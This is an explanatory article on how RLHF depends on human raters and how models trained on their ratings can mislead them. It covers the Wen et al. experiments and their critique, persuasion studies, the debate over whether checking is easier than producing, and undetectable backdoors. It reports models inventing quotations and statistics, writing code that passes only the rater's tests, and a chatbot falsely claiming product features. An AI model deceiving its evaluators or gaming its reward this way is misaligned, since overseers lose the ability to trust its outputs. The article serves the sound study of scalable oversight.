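# Making human raters harder to fool: critique models, expertise, time and quality checks in training from human feedback

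## How does training on human ratings work, and where can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different skill from answering a question helpfully or truthfully. RLHF narrows this gap by having people, called raters, compare or score the model's answers, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the ones they approved. Papers also call raters labelers, annotators or contractors.

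In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on human ratings. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The method works because judging an answer usually takes a person less time and effort than writing a good one. But training on human ratings is limited by people's ability to judge the output correctly, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

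### From ratings to reward

OpenAI's 2022 procedure is still a good guide to the steps. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave them a screening test. The contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting model. The engineers then had their models answer some 33,000 prompts several times each, and a rater ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

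Even so, people cannot rank everything that a model writes in the course of training. Engineers therefore build a stand-in, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Only differences between these numbers carry meaning. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

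If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes the task as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that may differ from person to person. The raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model averages over such disagreement, but it can't average out a mistake that most raters share, because the mistake looks like a preference in the data.

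The last step uses no human judgement at all. The model in training, which engineers call the policy, receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifts the policy's probabilities toward answers that scored well. The algorithm does not maximize the score alone. In the form that *Back to Basics* (2024) gives, it maximizes the average of

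r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty the policy's text loses coherence. Ouyang and colleagues included it to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, that is, from running up scores that no longer reflect what raters like. The penalty charges for distance, whether the new answers are better or only better-looking, so its effect on hidden flaws is a matter to settle by experiment.

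In production, developers usually keep updating the preference data, prompts and reward models over several rounds, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Raters' mistakes in one round can therefore return in the next, when they judge answers from a policy that their earlier ratings shaped.

### Three quantities that can come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that "reward" can mean.

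Developers want to train for true quality, for instance that a program is correct. Even approximating a measure of it takes several experts with no time limit for each item, which costs too much for training at any scale. In practice, developers collect a rater's judgement, usually from one person in a hurry. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which people under load take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model's score approximates that judgement, with the same weaknesses and some of its own.

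Raters' working conditions can be poor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an article on the platforms that supply raters, describes a communications expert who worked on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests how much a rater's judgement may differ from that of an unhurried expert.

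A gap between the rater's judgement and the reward model is easier to deal with than a gap between true quality and the rater's judgement. Researchers once optimized a summarizer against an automatic scoring formula and got barely readable summaries, which anyone who looked at them could reject. When the rater's judgement is itself wrong, inspecting the outputs does not help much, because whoever inspects them has the same weaknesses as the rater. Wen and colleagues apply this point to developers who spot-check their own model.

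When raters check only a few cases, training can reward programs that are wrong. Suppose a rater is judging a program that should report whether a whole number is prime. The rater tries 7, gets "yes", tries 8, gets "no", and approves. A program that only checks whether the number is odd would give the same two answers but fail on 9, which the rater did not try. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators did little more checking than this. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark the programs came from had about 34 per problem. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators' own verdicts.

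Suppose the policy writes 100 prime-checkers before training. Ten are correct, 30 only check whether the number is odd, and 60 fail on 7 or 8. The rater approves the first two groups, 40 programs in all. If, as a simplification, training eliminates the rejected kinds and keeps the approved kinds in the same proportions, the next 100 programs will contain 25 correct ones and 75 that only check whether the number is odd.

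The false approval rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater judges correct. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater catches, so the two rates add up to 100%.

| | Correct, approved | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | False approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 of 90 = 33% | 60 of 90 = 67% |
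| After training | 25 | 75 | 0 | 75 of 75 = 100% | 0 of 75 = 0% |

Approval rises from 40% to 100% and correctness from 10% to 25%, although the rater does exactly the same thing in both rows. A detection rate therefore depends on both the rater and the outputs being rated, and a rate measured on one stream of outputs may not hold for another. The correct program also never gets a higher reward than the oddness test, so nothing in training favors it. Real training is messier than this arithmetic, but Wen and colleagues did see false approvals rise when they had people judge the trained models.

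### Why a selected error differs from a random one

Raters also slip for no reason that has to do with the output: they get tired, or click the wrong button. Take a rater who approves one wrong program in three, whatever is in it, and rejects one correct program in ten. Correct programs then earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33. The difference is

1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate = 1 − 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.57

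*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automated checkers, gives this quantity as the factor by which errors shrink the training signal. At 0.57, the signal is weaker but still favors correct programs, and no kind of wrong program is rewarded more than another. The rater in the prime example also approved one wrong program in three at the start, but one kind of wrong program passed every time, and training made that kind more common.

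*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction by training two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker exists, and deliberately corrupting the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Other runs used a checker that approved any answer containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy plateaued at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Such a collapse can happen even when the false approval rate is very low at first, because an untrained model rarely produces the keyword. A keyword that worked only half the time did not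 cause a collapse.

These checkers were programs, and human raters wouldn't approve an answer because it contained the word "python", so applying the results to people is an inference. The results suggest mistakes that vary from rater to rater do less harm than a habit the whole pool shares, such as testing only small inputs or trusting anything with a statistic in it.

In studies of automated checkers, random errors can do serious harm, and some systematic errors do little. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one model lost under four points when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, while another collapsed at 30%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the false approvals produced by a test suite already in use, which are systematic because they are concentrated in particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not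 affect accuracy on held-out problems. The overall error rate is not enough to predict which of these outcomes a developer will get.

### The rater as the part under attack

Training draws many outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If some kinds score well because raters miss their flaws, the effect on the raters resembles that of an attacker who keeps trying things against a computer system until one gets through, even though no one intends an attack. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong optimization against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous models.

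A rater's record of catching ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well that rater will catch the mistakes that appear late in training. Gupta and Joshi find the same problem with automated checkers, whose published error rates come almost entirely from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they cite, an AI checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% as the model grew stronger.

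To make raters harder to fool, researchers and data companies have tried more time, better pay, expert knowledge and gold questions (tasks whose answers the employer already knows). They have also tried critique models, which write out the problems they find in an answer, and debates in which two models argue opposite sides.

### How far raters still matter in 2026

Much of the reward in current training no longer comes from people judging outputs. For code and mathematics, developers run tests or compare the final answer with a key, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most work has no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on data workers, explains that a computer can't check a financial analysis or advertising copy the way it checks whether code runs, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good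 work consists of.

The result is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second AI model uses to score answers. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 5 points for citing the right statute, 3 for stating the deadline, and −4 for inventing a case. A memo that cites the right statute, omits the deadline, and invents a case gets (5 − 4) / 8, or about 0.13.

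Many people are paid to produce training data. Mercor, a start-up that sells such data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Contractors also still grade work directly, and Fortune (2026) describes them scoring financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. The older kind of rating, based on preferences, continues too. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and the company's report on Claude Opus 4.8, as ConductAtlas quotes it, says that paid workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Neither document, as cited here, gives proportions.

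Automated scoring involves the same three quantities. The goal is still true quality, but criteria or tests written by people replace the rater's judgement, and an AI grader's verdict replaces the reward model's score. The criteria or tests can depart from true quality, and the verdict can depart from the criteria or tests. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29% when researchers expanded the tests in a standard coding benchmark eightyfold. They also describe AI graders that approve an answer consisting of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because the grader rewarded them.

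Some evidence, however, suggests that graders need not be very good. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with graders of varying price and accuracy. Two cheap options came within one to three points, on average, of the best grader in each setting and cut grading costs by about 99%. Very weak graders did harm, and one small model ended up well below where it had started. Three leading AI models gave the final scores. The only human check was by two experts, who reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts and found no errors. Plesner and colleagues concede that these models may share biases with the graders used in training, in which case an answer that exploited a shared bias would have scored higher both in training and in the final test.

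## Do models trained on human ratings learn to fool the raters?

Wen and colleagues ran the fullest test of this question. They had people judge a model's outputs before and after training on a reward meant to stand in for human approval. After training, people approved more outputs, including many more incorrect ones, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Other researchers have since examined the training code and found that, on one of the two tasks, the model had almost no chance of learning to produce correct outputs. The human measurements are still valid, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one Wen's team drew.

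### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark. The starting models, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming, had 7 billion parameters each.

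For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models and ran reinforcement learning separately against each. The task-specific model was trained on about 8,500 human judgments of an answer and its argument, collected without time limits in an earlier study of debate. The general model was trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. The programming task had no comparable set of human judgments, so the researchers used the two-test rule from the pilot study as the reward. Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with that rule than with whether the program worked, for which the correlation was 0.49.

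Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork judged the reading task, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 and 20 people and, after a trial round, dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's, or tested carelessly. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could do little more than search it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on inputs they chose. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

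For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had raters judge the outputs of the starting model and the trained model. Raters did not know which model had written an output, and none saw the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that each output was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

### What changed after training

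| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the changes in approvals and rater errors show which outputs received the extra approvals. A rater errs either by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. On programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. With correctness flat, practically all the new approvals must have gone to wrong programs. For reading with the task-specific reward, the same arithmetic gives about 11 points more approvals of wrong answers and about 5 points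 fewer approvals of correct ones. Those raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

The false approval rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so harder questions for the trained model can't explain the rise. But this leaves only about 100 questions per setting. If each question received one verdict per model, the margin of error on each rise is roughly 13 points, so the true increase on programs could be anywhere from about 5 points to over 30. Error rates also rose for 71% of the readers under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one, and 90% of the programmers, though with only ten programmers the last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

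Raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' outputs. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they didn't test whether more time would have helped. Readers also became more confident in their mistakes and more often marked a wrong answer as certainly correct. Programmers moved toward 75% confidence instead, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

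The researchers also trained a comparison model with a reward for true correctness, and people judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. So whether reinforcement learning makes outputs misleading depends on the reward. In the reading task, though, this reward depended only on the answer and ignored the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". That comparison therefore changes two things at once, because the reward was truthful and the model was no longer under pressure to sound persuasive. The programming comparison is cleaner because the program was the whole output. Raters in that task became both more confident and better calibrated.

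### How the wrong outputs got through

On the reading task, the model already invented evidence before training, but it was often nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. Asked about the funding of open-access journals, the model defended the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic figures, and the rater wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is harder to catch than invented evidence, because a rater who checks the passage will find the line.

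The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, and raters noticed. After training, the model defended its chosen answer throughout, and its errors about cause and effect became harder to spot.

When raters checked programs, the starting model's wrong code typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong code could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but the rater approved the trained model's program because it passed every test the rater thought of.

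The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code for single tasks) and more tangled branching, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which the model had learned to pass. The programs also had fewer of the obvious signs of error that raters look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked back at earlier customers without checking that there were any, and the rater spotted this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests.

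There were fewer obvious bugs, but as with the prime-checkers, the errors that remained were the ones raters miss. These hand-picked cases illustrate the tactics but don't show how common each one was. The researchers measured only the loss of readability across many programs.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs without raters, using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on human ratings.

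### What the reading model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment, intending to build on this work. The trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen's team released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They suspected the cause was the training code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o, it judged that the shortened text didn't contain enough to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but none of the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't check whether an argument is correct, so it can only reward arguments for sounding right. A policy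 that can't find the answer can then raise its score only by arguing more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a newer model that can handle long texts. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

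This is strong evidence against reading the experiment as what ordinary training does by default. It does not show that the repaired model was easy to judge, however. The false approval rate covers only wrong answers, and the repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, but the critics did not show raters those answers. They also did not retest the version that had the cut passages with people. Their definition of gaming the reward required accuracy to fall, so it would exclude a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat. Their prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story, so invented quotations, one of the tactics that had worked on raters, could no longer pass as genuine.

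Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that many developers without a large lab's computing budget cut texts in the same way. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long article in limited time. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way, even though the code gave the policy part of the text. Readers therefore couldn't have worked out what happened.

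A reward model that never sees the passage exaggerates the limits of a hurried rater, who even in three minutes can search the passage for a quotation. The raters gained little from having the passage, though. Even on the starting model's outputs, they misjudged 41 to 43% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The reading result shows what happens when the reward can't reflect at all whether an answer is true. Training on ratings from people who can check some of the facts should do less damage, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

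The programming result holds up better, since its flaw is much milder than the one in the reading task. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model toward dense code and so explain part of the loss of readability, but the critics did not rerun this training. The hand-made two-test rule is also weak because it does not assess the code itself. A real rater might have marked down unreadable programs, and training would then have favored readable ones.

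Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model can more often earn its reward by being right, as the repaired reading run suggests, but it can also write more convincing wrong answers, so it could fool raters either less or more. Wen and colleagues did not test larger models, raters of differing ability, or any of the aids, such as model-written critiques, that they recommend testing on misleading errors.

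### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar effect when they trained small chatbots (7 and 8 billion parameters) to advise shoppers. As in the reading task, whoever gave the reward could not see the facts, because only the chatbot could see the list of product features. Rewarding the chatbot for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat raised satisfaction, but the customer's real benefit fell below zero, meaning that the customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

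Training improved real benefit when the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. In a user study, chatbots trained this way did better on both benefit and satisfaction. But the evaluator during training was another language model, so the results are evidence about this way of collecting feedback and only indirectly about human raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the models from this work became more indifferent to the truth after training on immediate feedback, but it isn't an independent replication because it tests the same models.

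In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much 19 language models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and wherever training or prompting made models more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. Because the models were deliberately made persuasive, the result doesn't show that training on ordinary ratings would make them so. It does show that a model optimized to persuade can change people's opinions more even as its claims become less accurate.

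*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger contest, in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. Most conversations were about British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also got people to give an average of nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity.

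The AI was probably more persuasive than the debaters because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05).

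That last figure matters for raters because it suggests that people reading fluent, dense text do not spot the false parts by intuition. Even at a minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take longer than the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The invented statistics that convinced the raters in the reading task would have worked the same way.

But these participants were not raters. Nobody paid them to find errors or told them to look for any, and a policy opinion has no correct answer to check against, so the study could not measure a false approval rate. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, whereas models trained on ratings are not told to. Months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this is less reassuring for rating work than it seems, because a rater's verdict goes into the training data soon after the reading,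 long before the effect can wear off.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online workers compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and then explained their choice. Four times per worker, the researchers secretly showed the rejected response and said it was the one the worker had picked. The workers noticed 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. The page that asked for reasons showed only one response, so noticing a swap depended on remembering unfamiliar text, which even a good judge may fail to do. Still, the result casts doubt on asking raters to justify their choices as a check on their judgment, since most of them justified a choice they had not made.

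## Is checking an answer easier than producing one when the flaw is hidden?

Every method for making raters harder to fool assumes that judging work takes less effort and skill than producing it. If that is true, a rater with some extra time or help can supervise a model that is better than the rater at the task. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this assumption as central to many methods of scalable oversight, which use AI help to let people judge work they could not judge well alone. The assumption is well supported for ordinary errors but much less so for hidden flaws, the errors a rater is unlikely to notice, especially when training has selected them because raters miss them.

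### The case for easy checking

Factoring is a clear case where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors can be checked in a split second but are practically impossible to find.

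NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is to decide whether any set of true and false values meets every condition in a long list, where a condition might be "a is true or b is false or c is true". With 50 variables there are about a million billion combinations to search, but checking a proposed one only means reading down the list. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

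Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that checking is easier than producing well outside mathematics too. The essay defends the plan of OpenAI, where Leike worked, to train models on human judgments with AI help. Its examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers who can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers who judge work in much less time than it takes to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but is quick to check. That example also shows a limit, because a user can see in minutes that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

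Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But even committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree about the papers that exploit it.

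### What the comparison with NP leaves out

By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P ≠ NP therefore implies that some easily checked problems are hard to solve, not that most real tasks are easy to check. For some tasks, producing a solution is much easier than checking one. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, by keeping it simple, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

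Checking can still be easy in this example, because a customer who asked for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. The checker then only has to refuse programs that are hard to judge, rather than judge every possible program. This works as long as the checker notices that a program is hard to judge, so it fails when a program looks simple but isn't.

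Showing that a flaw exists is also usually easier than showing that none does. One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. There is usually no similarly short way to show that a program has no bugs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take nearly 600 years. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use this difference by training a model to point out flaws that a person then only has to confirm, though a person or model still has to find each flaw first.

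### Flaws selected to escape notice

Suppose a model writes an argument with 20 steps, and the rater has time to check five but recognizes an error in any step they check. If one step is wrong and its position is random, the rater catches it 25% of the time. If the rater always checks the first five steps, training can move the errors to the other 15 and reduce the detection rate to zero. The rater has to check all 20 steps to be sure the argument is correct, because an error in any unchecked step would go unnoticed.

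The rater can do better by picking five steps at random each time. The detection rate then stays at 25% wherever the error is, so wrong arguments still earn less than correct ones on average. But random checking protects only against errors placed to avoid the rater's checks. A rater who can't recognize an error, such as a citation of a law that a court has struck down, will pass it even after checking that step.

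John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this second kind of failure is the normal one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, to how easy they think checking is. Wentworth expects that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find defects he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these defects, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects the same of research delegated to AI systems, because people don't know what to look for in it.

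His evidence is thin. It consists mainly of a prediction about household goods and an earlier dispute over portable air conditioners, and testing the prediction properly would take detailed research on many products. The example doesn't quite contradict the claim that checking is easier than making, since finding the faults in a refrigerator is much less work than building a better one. But it suggests that checking can be easier than making and still take more effort than people are willing to put in. For raters, that limit matters more than whether checking is easier, because training depends on the errors they catch in the minutes they have.

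A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post about an earlier statement of the same plan, points out that rewarding research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Leike concedes much of this in his essay. He writes that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators", and that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than others. His example is Go programs that play better than any human but still lose to simple tricks. He also thinks that when code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

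Checking is sometimes harder than producing. It is easier to write a signature than to tell whether a given signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture than to recognize it once encrypted. Leike does not think these exceptions defeat the plan. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that checking only needs to be easier on the tasks people care about, which for him include academic research. Neither he nor Wentworth offers measurements on flaws that training has selected, which are the flaws they disagree about most.

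### A flaw that no practical check can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings the checker always fails. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank tests it on applications with known outcomes and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, and get whatever decision it wants.

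Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about backdoors hidden in classifiers. The first applies to any classifier, when the checker can submit inputs and see the outputs. Even with the original, clean classifier for comparison, the checker cannot find, in any practical amount of computing time, an input on which the two classifiers differ. In the second, the checker has the model's full internal description and its training data, and still cannot detect the backdoor. The proof of this stronger result covers only specific learning methods, which are much simpler than a modern language model. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a practical time, the kind of assumption that digital signatures and encryption rely on.

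In this setting, producing a clean classifier is easier than checking one. The bank can train a clean classifier itself by ordinary methods, but it cannot tell whether someone else's is clean. Extra time, better pay, more expertise or an AI assistant would not help, because the proof covers every checker with a realistic amount of computing power. The company could still easily show that the classifier misbehaves by altering one application. A critique model would have to find such an application to do the same, which it can't do without the key.

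The proof assumes a maker who plants the flaw on purpose and keeps a secret. Training on ratings has no such maker, and raters miss many of the flaws it reinforces only because they are rushed or don't know the subject. So the result rules out a general guarantee that enough checking will find every flaw, but it doesn't show that flaws from ordinary training can't be found.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. One is to verify the training process instead of the finished model, though this requires much more computing from the trainer. Another is to add random noise to each input so that tiny changes no longer have an effect. That works only if the user has some idea of how large the changes are, since a company that knows what noise to expect can plan around it.

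### When a model can tell that an answer is bad but not say why

A critique model might miss a flaw because it has no information about it, or it might have the information and fail to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the second problem. They trained models of five sizes to write answers, to estimate whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write critiques. The same model learned all three tasks, so any knowledge it used for one should have been available for the others. They then compared the three abilities on a single scale:

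| Ability | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Generating (G) | Take one answer from the model |
| Discriminating (D) | Take two answers and keep the one that the model rates as less likely to have a flaw |
| Critiquing (C) | Take two answers, have the model criticize both, and keep the one whose critique a person finds less serious |

Each score is the quality of the answer that is left. One measure of quality is how often that answer beats a single answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. G is then 50% by definition. D and C can reach at most 75%, because half the time the better of the two answers is the original one, which counts as a tie, and half the time it is the other one, which wins. If D were 65% and C were 60%, the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be 5 points, which would mean that the model's rating helped select good answers in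 a way that its written critiques did not.

The models could usually improve on a single answer by either method. The gap between discriminating and critiquing was positive when models summarized a passage or solved lists of true-or-false conditions like the one above. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques selected better answers than ratings did. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same across model sizes. On most of the artificial tasks, it may have shrunk as models grew, but the trend was the opposite on the reading questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it's unclear whether anyone can close it in general.

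A positive gap does not prove that a model is withholding flaws. The model could, for example, learn to recognize the style of a human writer who often makes mistakes, and so rate an answer correctly without being able to name a particular flaw. The critique score also benefits from human checking, because a model can guess at flaws and leave a person to reject the bad guesses.

The more serious problem is with the summaries, where people's judgments served as the truth. Raters in the same project missed flaws that they noticed once a model pointed them out, and any flaw that people consistently miss is absent from all three scores. A small gap would also be little reassurance about flaws that neither the model's rating nor its critique picks up, because the method measures how much of what a model can detect reaches the rater, not how much the model can detect.

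Leike, who worked on the project, wrote in his essay that he found the result encouraging. He called the gap surprisingly small and said the team had since struggled to find a clear case of it, both in toy tasks and in a set of programs made for the purpose. But he was worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew. He also considered the case of a model that uses a correct hunch it can't justify, such as that a certain large number is prime. He wrote that an assistant could point out the missing evidence, and people would then reject the work. This is the same rule as sending back a program that doesn't obviously stop, and it means some good work is rejected.

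### Training answers to be checkable

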